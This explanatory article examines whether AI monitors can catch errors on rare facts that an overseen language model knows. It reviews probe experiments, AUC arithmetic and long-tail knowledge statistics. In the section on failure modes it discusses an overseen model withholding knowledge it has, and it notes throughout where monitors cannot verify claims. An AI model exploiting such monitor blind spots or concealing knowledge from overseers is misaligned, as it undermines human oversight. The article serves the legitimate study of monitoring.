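# Do AI monitors miss rare facts that the model they oversee knows?

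## Monitors, self-knowledge and rare facts

AI monitoring means using one AI system to check another's output. Both are usually large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and learn many facts in the process. The *overseen model* gives answers, and the *monitor* reads each one and passes or flags it. A monitor without a search engine cannot check a claim against a fact it never learned.

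Suppose a user asks when a small museum in a provincial town opened, and the overseen model replies "1887". The monitor could reject 1087 or 2087 by reasoning, but reasoning can't narrow the answer to a single year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which put founding-year questions about museums and other institutions to some 200 models, calculates that a plausible range of 1500 to 2025 leaves about 500 candidate years, or roughly 9 bits of information that a model must have memorized. A monitor that hasn't memorized the year can't tell whether 1887 or 1889 is correct.

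### Three ways a monitor can fail

The monitor may be unable to judge whether a claim, such as the year "1887", is true. Experiments on this kind of failure give a judge model a finished answer and compare its verdict with the truth. Recall tests like Li's measure whether a model can produce the fact at all, whereas a monitor sees the year written out and only has to recognise it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, asking about each one forwards (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Nearly all the models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to supply the answer, but none did clearly worse when they could pick it from a list. Recall tests therefore probably overstate how often a monitor fails to judge a claim, though a real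 monitor gets a single claim rather than a list of options.

A monitor may also be unable to predict whether the overseen model will get a question right. It can make a decent prediction without knowing anything about the museum, if it has noticed that small models do badly on questions about provincial museums. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the correctness of a given model's answer can be predicted from the question alone. A monitor falls back on this kind of prediction when it cannot judge whether "1887" is correct. The prediction is then wrong for exceptions, such as the one provincial museum that the overseen model happened to learn about.

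Finally, the overseen model may reply "I don't know", or give a wrong year, even though it has 1887 in memory, and the monitor may not detect the withheld knowledge. This case has the least evidence. Calderon and colleagues show that models hold many facts they fail to produce. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts in the test when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to each one, but they failed on between a quarter and a third when asked directly without time to reason. Li found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from 73.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6, and attributes the drop mostly to more frequent refusals. A monitor would be wrong to treat either model's failure to answer as ignorance. However, neither experiment includes a model that conceals an answer on purpose, so they show that hidden knowledge exists but provide little evidence about catching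 a model that hides it.

A monitor can easily have one of these abilities without the other. For example, a monitor that recalls 1887 can judge the claim correctly but be unable to predict whether the overseen model will get it right.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it

The question of whether monitors miss rare facts that the overseen model knows has two parts. The first is whether there is a *knowledge gap*, meaning facts that the overseen model can recall and the monitor cannot. In principle, this is simple to test by asking both models the same questions and marking their answers. The second part is about self-knowledge. It asks whether the overseen model has some internal sign that it is about to be right, and whether an outsider can get the same information another way.

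Philosophers call the human version privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. A similar test for a language model must separate what the model knows from its assessment of what it knows. *AwarenessBench* (2026) does this by asking the model a question in one turn of a conversation and asking in a separate turn whether it was able to answer correctly.

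The two abilities may rely on different mechanisms. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows an entity appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it. If so, a familiar name could activate the first mechanism even when the others retrieve nothing useful.

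In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the wrong answers of two small open models by cause. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, then checked how far the output shifted. A small shift meant the answer was a guess with little connection to the subject. If the output shifted a lot, the model had used a real but misleading association, such as Barack Obama's link to Chicago when it gives that city as his birthplace. Internally, these misleading associations looked much like correct recall. The paper concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and only incidentally whether what it recalls is true.

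A model's confidence can be misleading in a similar way. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that six models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. On questions about films and songs, most of the models were surer of a wrong answer the more often it appeared alongside the subject of the question in Wikipedia. This link was mostly absent for basketball players' birthplaces, and the study is correlational. So a model can know a rare fact without showing any sign of it, and can be sure of a popular mistake. Showing that a model knows facts its monitor doesn't is therefore not proof that it has better self-knowledge, which needs separate evidence.

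### Hidden states, probes and AUC

A language model processes a question in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, typically thousands, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To train a probe to predict whether the model will answer correctly, researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers. They record the hidden state at the end of each question and whether the model then answered correctly, and fit the weights to these data.

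Ashuach and colleagues train probes to predict whether the overseen model gets a question right, varying only the source of the hidden states. A *self-probe* uses the overseen model's own hidden states. An *external probe* uses those of another model given the same question, so it stands in for a monitor, or for a *peer monitor* when the two models are similar in size or ability. This stand-in is fairly well informed, since it is trained on the overseen model's track record, but it never sees the answer it is assessing.

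To score a probe, researchers commonly use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Take six questions, of which the overseen model answers three correctly and three incorrectly. The self-probe ranks them from most to least promising as follows:

right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong

There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The top two right answers each beat all three wrong ones, and the last right answer beats two, which makes eight wins out of nine and an AUC of 0.89. Now let an external probe produce this ranking:

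right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong

It ranks three pairs correctly, then two, then one, for an AUC of 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5. The difference between the probes, 0.22, is the *self-knowledge advantage*, which Ashuach and colleagues call the "premium gap". In their experiments, the advantage on factual questions was far smaller, a few hundredths, and it appeared consistently only among questions that one of two models answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

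AUC depends only on the ranking of the answers. Having ten wrong answers for every right one would not by itself raise or lower it, which is useful when the facts are rare and right answers scarce. The imbalance would make the estimate noisier, though, and AUC does not show where a monitor should set the threshold between passing and flagging an answer.

In Llama-3-8B, one of the two models Cheang and colleagues tested, probes distinguished unconnected guesses from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which internal signal they read. For misleading associations, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.69. A predictor that used only the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page scored 0.87 on the guesses and 0.48 on the misleading associations. Any monitor can look up page views, so much of what a self-probe detects may be public information about how obscure the question is. The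 comparison with an external probe therefore matters more than the self-probe's own score.

### The long tail

People write down some facts far more often than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the text of the web as following a steep power law, in which most knowledge appears infrequently. In a simple version of this distribution, a million facts are ranked from most to least common, and the number of documents that state a fact is one million divided by its rank.

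| Rank of the fact | Documents that state it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

Nine in ten facts then appear in ten documents or fewer. These 900,000 facts, called the *long tail*, together make up about 16% of everything stated, while the 1,000 most common facts, just 0.1% of the facts, make up just over half. A model's training text therefore repeats each of the most common facts many times but includes a typical fact only a handful of times.

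The cutoff for rare, or "long-tail", facts is a convention, so a fact that is rare in one study may be middling in another. *TailNLG* (2026) ranks entities (people, places, works and so on) by the number of claims recorded about each. It counts an entity as long-tail if it falls outside the top 20%, which hold 80% of the claims. Calderon and colleagues use the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages.

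A more serious mistake is to confuse the frequency of a fact with the frequency of its subject. *Fact frequency* means the number of training documents that state the particular fact. A world-famous museum may appear in millions of documents, of which three mention the year its east staircase was rebuilt. A small provincial museum may appear in forty, of which thirty-five are directory entries that give its founding year. The provincial museum's founding year is then a more frequent fact than the year the famous museum's staircase was rebuilt.

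Many studies use the subject's popularity anyway, because it is easy to measure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used Wikipedia page views partly because matching names across billions of words takes massive computation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the fact more directly by counting documents that mention both subject and answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. When subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, counting the subject alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained their own models on a fully labelled copy of Wikipedia and likewise found that joint appearances tracked accuracy better than page views did. Popularity is therefore weakest as a measure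 for the rare facts at issue here. The page-view results from Cheang and from Calderon are, strictly speaking, about obscure subjects rather than rare facts.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that the self-knowledge advantage is larger for rare facts than for common ones. To test it, one would sort questions into bins by fact frequency, keep the same overseen model and the same monitor throughout, and compute for each bin

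advantage = AUC of the self-probe − AUC of the external probe.

The hypothesis predicts a larger value in low-frequency bins than in high-frequency ones. The value has to be computed within each bin because, across the whole range, both probes can score well just by detecting which questions are obscure. No known study has done this.

According to the argument for the hypothesis, every model knows the common facts, so one model's internal states are a good guide to whether another will answer correctly about them. Whether a model has retained a fact from four documents depends more on chance, including which pages its developers collected, when those pages came up in training, and what else competed for the model's capacity. A monitor with a different training history has no access to these details, but the overseen model's own hidden states may indicate whether it retained the fact.

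The rival hypothesis says that the advantage peaks at middling frequency, because nobody knows the rarest facts. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose that two peer models each know a given share of the facts in a bin, independently of one another. (Real peers overlap more, having trained on much of the same text.)

| Share of the bin each model knows | Facts only the overseen model knows, as a share of the bin | The same facts, as a share of all the overseen model knows |
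|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | about 5% | 95% |

As a share of all questions, knowledge gaps are most common for facts of middling rarity, as the rival explanation predicts. But as a share of the facts that the overseen model knows, the gaps grow steadily with rarity, and the monitor lacks nearly all of the rarest of these facts. Both columns describe the same pair of models, so a claim that monitors fail "most" on rare facts means little unless it specifies which share is meant.

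The table covers knowledge gaps only. AUC compares right answers with wrong ones however few the right ones are, so scarcity alone would not shrink the self-knowledge advantage. The advantage would shrink if the few right answers in the rarest bin were lucky guesses, because the overseen model would have no memory behind them for a self-probe to detect, and both probes' AUCs would fall towards 0.5. The median model got about 8% of Li's hardest questions right, which Li attributes partly to lucky or half-informed guessing. If the right answers instead come from memories of one or two documents, the advantage could keep growing through to the rarest bin.

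The position of any peak will also depend on the model. Calderon and colleagues found that, even on the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, Gemini-3-Pro had 94.5% of the facts in memory and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For a model that strong, the facts that neither it nor its monitor knows are mostly outside Wikipedia. An experiment confined to Wikipedia might then show the advantage rising steadily up to the rarest bin and appear to confirm the hypothesis, only because it tested no facts rare enough to lie past the peak.

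## An experiment that found a self-knowledge advantage on facts

Ashuach and colleagues measured the self-knowledge advantage on factual questions without separating rare facts from common ones. Earlier experiments had found that outside models could predict a model's errors about as well as probes on its own hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that those experiments had missed a real advantage, because models of similar size tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They therefore also compared the probes on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one of two models gets right and the other gets wrong.

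### Models, questions and probes

The main experiment used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The last part of each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model served in turn as the overseen model and as a peer monitor for the other two. An appendix adds the larger Qwen-3-32B. Hidden states also came from an *embedding model*, which converts a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search and doesn't write answers.

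The models answered questions from five datasets. Three test factual recall: TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with 10,000 questions each, and Mintaka, with 4,000. HotpotQA normally comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer, but the researchers withheld them so the models had to rely on memory. The other two datasets are mathematical: MATH, with 10,000 problems, and GSM1K, with 1,000 school-level word problems. On factual questions, a response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

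The researchers recorded hidden states at every fifth layer at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the question, before the model began to answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer. An external probe for Llama, for example, used Gemma's hidden states to predict whether Llama would be right. The researchers averaged the AUCs over layers and subtracted the best external probe's score from the self-probe's.

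Ashuach and colleagues think of a hidden state as containing two kinds of information about whether the model will answer correctly. Public information, such as the question's topic, is available to any model that reads the question. Private information, such as whether the model has retrieved the answer from memory, is specific to one model. If the private information helps to predict correctness, self-probes should have an advantage.

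### All questions and disagreements

Across all the factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe, by about 0.02 on each dataset. Llama's and Qwen-2.5's self-probes roughly tied with the best external probe or did slightly worse. Even Gemma's lead is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because its hidden states also predicted the other models' success well. Probes on Gemma's hidden states performed best in seven of the nine combinations of overseen model and factual dataset, including Gemma's own three. Gemma may extract more public information from a question than the other models do.

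However, the two models in a pair were, on average, both right or both wrong on 83% of HotpotQA questions, 80% of TriviaQA and 77% of Mintaka. An external probe that detected only whether its own model would succeed would therefore usually be right about the overseen model too. This could hide a self-knowledge advantage, so Ashuach and colleagues tried to remove the effect by scoring the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

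They still trained the probes on all questions. If they had trained them only on disagreements, where one model is right and the other is wrong, an external probe on Gemma's hidden states could have learned to predict Llama's failures by detecting Gemma's successes.

The table shows the self-probe's AUC minus the best external probe's AUC, from the version of the analysis that includes Qwen-3-32B. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

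| Overseen model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017* | +0.018* | +0.021* | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | −0.013 | −0.020 |
| **Disagreements** | | | | | |
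| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 | −0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 | −0.090 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 | −0.173 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 | −0.024 |

On factual disagreements, the three smaller models' self-probes beat the external probes in all nine cases, by an average of 0.022 in AUC. The paper's figure of about 5% for this advantage is the share of the gap between the external probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1 that the self-probe closes. Probes built from small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns, gave similar results.

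All nine differences were significant before the 32B model was added to the comparison. Adding it left their sizes unchanged to three decimal places, but the Mintaka results for Gemma and Qwen-2.5 were no longer significant, probably because the correction for multiple tests became stricter. The tests compare ten overlapping splits of the same data, which tends to overstate certainty, so borderline significance deserves little weight.

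Of the models in the experiment, Qwen-3-32B comes closest to a strong model overseen by weaker monitors, and its results are mixed. Across all factual questions, the smaller models' hidden states predicted its success slightly better than its own did. On disagreements, it had an advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka. When Ashuach and colleagues use the best layer instead of averaging over layers, the smaller models' advantages grow to between 0.03 and 0.08, while the 32B model's are 0.005 on Mintaka, 0.012 on TriviaQA and 0.045 on HotpotQA. The paper's text describes the TriviaQA result as significant in both versions, but its table marks only the layer-averaged result as significant.

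Mintaka's questions may partly explain its weak result. For *Mintaka*, Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022) asked crowd workers to write questions, four-fifths of which had to involve counting, comparing or combining facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Rainier. About 14% have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can get right by luck. The marking rule adds noise, because a response containing "not" or "known" also matches the accepted answer "no". Mintaka is also the smallest factual dataset, with 805 to 973 disagreements for each pair of smaller models, compared with 1,588 to 2,320 on TriviaQA. The smaller sample makes significance harder to reach, but it doesn't explain why the 32B model's estimate is zero.

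In mathematics, the advantage disappeared or reversed. The large negative numbers on GSM1K are based on few questions (the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 per pair), but MATH had thousands of disagreements and still showed no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematical problem by reading it. Another possible explanation is that the hidden state was measured at the end of the question. A model may have retrieved a fact by then, but its success on a mathematical problem depends on a long solution it hasn't started writing. The hidden state may therefore contain little private information about the outcome, even if much more appears later.

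### Where in the network the advantage appears

On factual disagreements, the advantage was close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers, which mostly represent the question's wording and grammar. It became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, 25% to 40% of the way through the probed layers, and grew from there. There was no trend across layers on MATH, and the external probes did better at most layers on GSM1K.

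Ashuach and colleagues connect the factual pattern to memory retrieval. Cheang and colleagues had found that information about the subject of a question flows towards the answer in the middle layers, which is roughly where the advantage begins. This fits the idea that a self-probe detects whether the overseen model has found something in memory, but the evidence is only a correlation. Ashuach and colleagues suggest testing the idea more directly by altering the hidden state along the direction the probe uses and checking whether the model's accuracy changes.

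### How close the probes are to guessing

An advantage of 0.02 could separate two good probes or two useless ones. The paper plots the AUCs themselves, and it is possible to estimate them from its printed numbers. The share of the gap closed is

share = (self AUC − external AUC) / (1 − external AUC),

so the external AUC equals 1 minus the advantage divided by the share. For Llama on TriviaQA disagreements, the advantage is 0.018 and the share is 3.5%. Dividing gives 0.514, so the external probe's AUC was about 0.486 and the self-probe's about 0.504. The same calculation for the other factual disagreements gives the following estimates, with the external probe first.

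| Overseen model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Qwen-3-32B | – | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

Rounding in the published figures could move an estimate up or down by about 0.02. The calculation doesn't work for the 32B model on Mintaka because its advantage there is too small. For the three smaller models, the estimates are consistent with the paper's charts of these scores, whose axes run from roughly 0.48 to 0.60. Even at the best layer, no self-probe scores above about 0.61 by the same calculation.

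So on the questions where the advantage appears, neither probe is much better than chance. Suppose the overseen model is wrong in 1,000 of 2,000 disagreements, and a monitor flags the 1,000 answers with the lowest scores. Flagging at random would catch 500 of the wrong answers. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an external probe with the smaller models' average AUC of 0.517 would catch about 512, and a self-probe with the average of 0.539 would catch about 528.

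A deployed monitor also can't identify the disagreements in advance, since that requires the right answers. It has to handle every question, and across the full factual sets both kinds of probe scored around 0.75. Ashuach and colleagues suggest on their project page that model-specific signals could help with monitoring and detecting false answers, but their results imply that replacing a good external probe with a self-probe would not reliably improve performance on a typical mix of questions.

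A monitor that also reads the answer might do better than these probes, particularly if it can recognise the fact. The probes' near-chance scores therefore do not measure how well a monitor can judge a finished claim.

### Does the choice of questions create the advantage?

Restricting the test to disagreements was meant to stop external probes from benefiting from the overlap between models, but it may also penalise them. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain some sign of whether Gemma will succeed. Because the two models usually succeed together, a probe trained on all questions learns that this sign also predicts success for Llama. In the disagreement subset, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so using the sign would make the external probe score worse than it would without that information.

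An extreme example shows how large the effect could be. Out of 100 questions, both models get 40 right and 40 wrong, the overseen model alone gets 10 right, and the external model alone gets the other 10 right. The external probe perfectly detects whether the external model will be right but nothing else, and the self-probe detects nothing.

| Questions scored | External AUC | Self AUC | Apparent advantage |
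|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| The 20 disagreements | 0.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| The 50 the external model got right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| The 50 the external model got wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The overseen model has no self-knowledge here, yet it appears to have a huge advantage on disagreements. The real probes are much less extreme. But for Llama on TriviaQA and Gemma on HotpotQA, the self-probe is barely better than guessing, and most of its advantage comes from the external probe's estimated AUC being below 0.5. For Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA, even the self-probe's estimated AUC is slightly below 0.5, and the difference still counts as a significant advantage.

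The MATH results show that selecting disagreements can reverse a good predictor's ranking. Across all MATH questions, both kinds of probe for Llama had AUCs of about 0.73. On disagreements, the same calculation gives about 0.38 for both, so they ranked Llama's failures above its successes more often than not. The self-probe's AUC fell as much as the external probe's, so the reversal gave neither an advantage. An AUC below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the external model's private information caused the reversal.

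*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a similar reversal. Four models answered mathematics and film questions and then judged whether their own answers were correct. Their judgements were usually right. Lu derived a direction in the models' hidden states from the difference between right and wrong answers in one subject, then applied it to answers in the other subject that the models had misjudged. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong. Lu's experiment involves no second model, only a conflict between the truth and a model's judgement of its own answers. In both settings, a readout fitted where two labels mostly agree may follow the wrong one where they disagree.

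Ashuach and colleagues do consider a related objection, that disagreements are unusually hard questions and self-probes might just handle hard questions better. They reply that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but external probes got much worse while self-probes kept an advantage. The estimated AUCs make this contrast look much weaker. For Gemma on TriviaQA, moving from all questions to disagreements lowered the external probe's AUC from about 0.73 to 0.50 and the self-probe's from about 0.75 to 0.53, so both fell sharply and the external probe fell only slightly more.

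The reply also doesn't rule out the wrong-way signal, because such a signal would cause this same extra loss for the external probe. The paper's reason for not training on disagreements even relies on the same fact, that one model's success on those questions implies the other's failure. Training on all questions stops the probe from learning to exploit this reversal, but the reversal can still mislead it.

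The penalty makes it harder to say how large the self-knowledge advantage is and which model has it. A wrong-way signal can widen the gap between the probes only if the external model's hidden states contain information about its own success that the overseen model's do not, which is a form of self-knowledge in the external model. If only Gemma had self-knowledge, its self-probe would beat a probe on Llama, and Llama's uninformative self-probe would also beat a misled probe on Gemma, so positive results in both directions are not two independent confirmations.

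The mathematics results are evidence that the effect is real. The researchers selected disagreements in the same way there and found no advantage, so selection alone is evidently not enough, and something about factual recall must contribute. Self-probes also beat the embedding model on factual disagreements. That model answers no questions, so it cannot carry a signal of its own success. However, a disagreement requires two models that answer, so it is unclear which questions this comparison used. Self-probes may also have done better because the embedding model represents obscure facts less well.

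A cleaner check would split the questions by whether the external model got them right and calculate the AUCs within each group. The external model would have the same outcome on every question in a group, so a signal of that outcome could no longer be systematically reversed. In the extreme example above, this removes the false advantage entirely. The check would need only the scores and answers the experiment already produced.

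Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, adapted the disagreement test to largely avoid this problem. They gave four models a hint towards one of two answers and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. Some monitors read the hidden states from the original exchange, and others read the same model's hidden states from a paraphrased or reformatted copy. Access to the original states raised the AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question would have changed the correct prediction. The researchers selected these cases by comparing two versions of a question, not by whether a rival model succeeded, so the selection didn't build in errors for any monitor. The result makes a small benefit from the original hidden states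 more believable, but the experiment tested susceptibility to hints within a single model, so it can't show that a model predicts its own factual recall better than another model does.

### Names and nouns alone

If a self-probe detects whether a model has retrieved a fact, the names in a question might matter more than the rest of it. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by reducing each question to its named entities and nouns. A question about Dante's birthplace would become something like "This text discusses Dante and city." They gave these sentences to the overseen model and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original questions correctly.

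The probes kept 53.7% of the original AUC's distance above 0.5 on Mintaka, 75.0% on TriviaQA and 73.5% on HotpotQA. At 75%, for example, an original AUC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.69. On GSM1K, the AUC fell to around 0.49, which makes sense because words like "savings account" are little help in judging how hard the arithmetic is. Oldfield and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where a monitor keeps much of its performance without the hidden states from the original text.

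The factual results suggest that the probes rely heavily on how familiar the model is with the people, places and things in a question. Familiarity probably depends on how often these subjects appeared in training, so this control is somewhat relevant to rare facts, but the researchers did not count documents to measure that frequency. A name also indicates the question's topic, such as sport or medieval history, and a probe could learn that the model is better at some topics than others. Even a perfect measure of the model's familiarity with Dante would only indicate how often he appeared in training, not how often the training data mentioned that he was born in Florence.

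The control also does not directly measure the self-knowledge advantage. It used only the overseen model's hidden states and did not isolate disagreements, so the information it recovered could be entirely public. On MATH, names and nouns recovered 75.6% of the signal, more than on any factual dataset, even though MATH showed no self-knowledge advantage. Linking the control to self-knowledge would require also running the reduced questions through the external models and comparing the two kinds of probe on the same questions.

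### How common the tested facts are

The factual datasets favour well-known subjects, so the measured advantage may be different for facts in the long tail. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA often asks about facts whose subject and answer appear together in 100 to 100,000 training documents. Their count could miss some of the rarest facts because it excludes questions with no matching documents, though they attributed most of those cases to errors in identifying names. Even so, a typical TriviaQA fact is far more common than most long-tail facts, which are stated in ten documents or fewer.

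Mintaka is probably more skewed. Sen and colleagues chose topics such as films, sports and politics for their broad appeal, and recruited only workers in the United States. The most frequent subjects across the 20,000 questions are the United States, its president and the Super Bowl. *SMARTCAL* (2024), which examines when models should use outside tools, added popularity data to Mintaka and obtained a test set of only 151 low-popularity questions, with 50 more in the training data. At Mintaka's disagreement rate of 23%, 151 questions would yield about 35 disagreements, too few to detect a difference of 0.02 in AUC.

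It is harder to tell how rare the facts in HotpotQA are. *HotpotQA* (2018) describes how workers wrote questions about pairs of linked Wikipedia pages. Only one page in each pair had to come from a set of 591 categories, which were selected from lists of popular pages. The other page could be obscure, so the dataset may contain more rare facts than those lists suggest.

This bias is common in question-answering datasets. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced the PopQA dataset partly because existing collections were often dominated by popular subjects. Models may still disagree more often on the rarer facts in the three datasets used here, since they are more likely to share knowledge of the common ones. Ashuach and colleagues did not report the popularity of the questions in the disagreement subset, so we can't tell from their results whether the advantage came from its rarer or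 more common facts.

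## Experiments in which outside models predicted errors as well

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Generalized Correctness Models* that models have little or no special insight into their own correctness. Their paper first circulated in 2025 and includes one of the experiments that Ashuach and colleagues suspected of missing a real advantage. Several other experiments support the paper's conclusion, and most of them let the outside model read the answer, as a real monitor would.

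### Two large models predicting each other's errors

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned the predicting model itself on roughly 10,000 examples, rather than fitting a probe to fixed hidden states. The predicting model learned to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether a model's answer was correct, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes".

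In one version, the predictor saw only the question. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses this setup to train models to predict their own accuracy, so that a model's confidence reflects its knowledge and not its skill at checking a finished answer. In the other version, the predictor also read the overseen model's response, typically a paragraph long.

| Overseen model | Predictor | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUC | With response: accuracy | With response: AUC |
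|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the answers, since it got 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama got 78.3%. The table supports this explanation, because Qwen's AUC for judging Llama's answers was 0.087 higher than Llama's own when the response was shown, but only 0.006 higher when it was not.

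For the question-only version, the paper mainly compares accuracies, which are not very informative here because a predictor that always answered "yes" would be right about 83.5% of the time for Qwen and 78.3% for Llama, slightly better than any of the trained predictors. The AUCs are more informative, and they are consistent with a small self-knowledge advantage. Qwen's AUC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when predicting Qwen and 0.006 higher when predicting Llama. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, the two gaps should be similar. Averaging over both overseen models cancels out general skill and leaves a self-prediction advantage of just over 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Llama3.1-8B paired with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.005 for Qwen3-8B paired with Qwen2.5-7B.

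These differences may be noise. Qwen2.5-7B's AUC for predicting itself is 0.719 in one of the paper's tables and 0.730 in another, so repeating the training can change a score by as much as the supposed advantage. The results are consistent with no advantage, but also with one of the size that Ashuach and colleagues found on disagreements.

When the predictor can see the response, the same averaging favours the outside model, by about 0.016 for the two large models and 0.014 for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason is that a model that has learned something false will tend to accept its own wrong answer when checking it, while another model may have learned the correct one. Xiao and colleagues also tried five smaller models as predictors without training them for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, but its AUC was lower on its own answers (0.79) than on those of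 the other four models (0.82 to 0.84). Mistral-7B was an exception and did best on its own answers, but its AUC there was only 0.63.

### What a monitor can learn from past answers

If self-knowledge matters little, one monitor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues built one, called a *generalized correctness model*, by training Qwen3-8B on responses from eight models. Each training example gave the overseen model's name, a question, the response and whether it was correct. On MMLU, this monitor correctly judged 82.9% of responses on average. Separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one model's responses (an eighth of the data), averaged 80.7%. The general monitor even judged Qwen3-8B's own answers better than a copy trained only on those answers, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.835.

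To find out what the general monitor had learned, Xiao and colleagues removed information from its input step by step. With only the question, it could still exploit the fact that models tend to fail on the same subjects, and it was about two percentage points more accurate than the single-record copies. Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised its accuracy by seven points and that of the copies by four. The letter let it check the answer against its own knowledge, and practice on many models evidently helped it do so. Adding the full response improved accuracy again, because the wording can hint at whether an answer is right. Removing the overseen model's name from the version with the answer letter lowered accuracy by less than three points.

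The monitor kept much of this skill on models and datasets it wasn't trained on. It had never seen Phi-3-mini's answers, but it was better at judging them than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them. After training on MMLU alone, it ranked TriviaQA answers by how likely they were to be correct as well as a monitor trained on TriviaQA did, although its probabilities were too far off to use without readjustment.

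For rare facts, the important step is from the question to the chosen answer. Xiao and colleagues expect a general monitor to help less on datasets where knowledge of the answers is scarcer. A monitor that never learned the fact would have to rely on the type of question and the tone of the response.

### Detectors that read another model's text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations in long responses. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each name or date as supported or not, and the detectors learned to predict these labels from a model's hidden states. The researchers trained one detector on each of five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then applied each detector to the other models' text.

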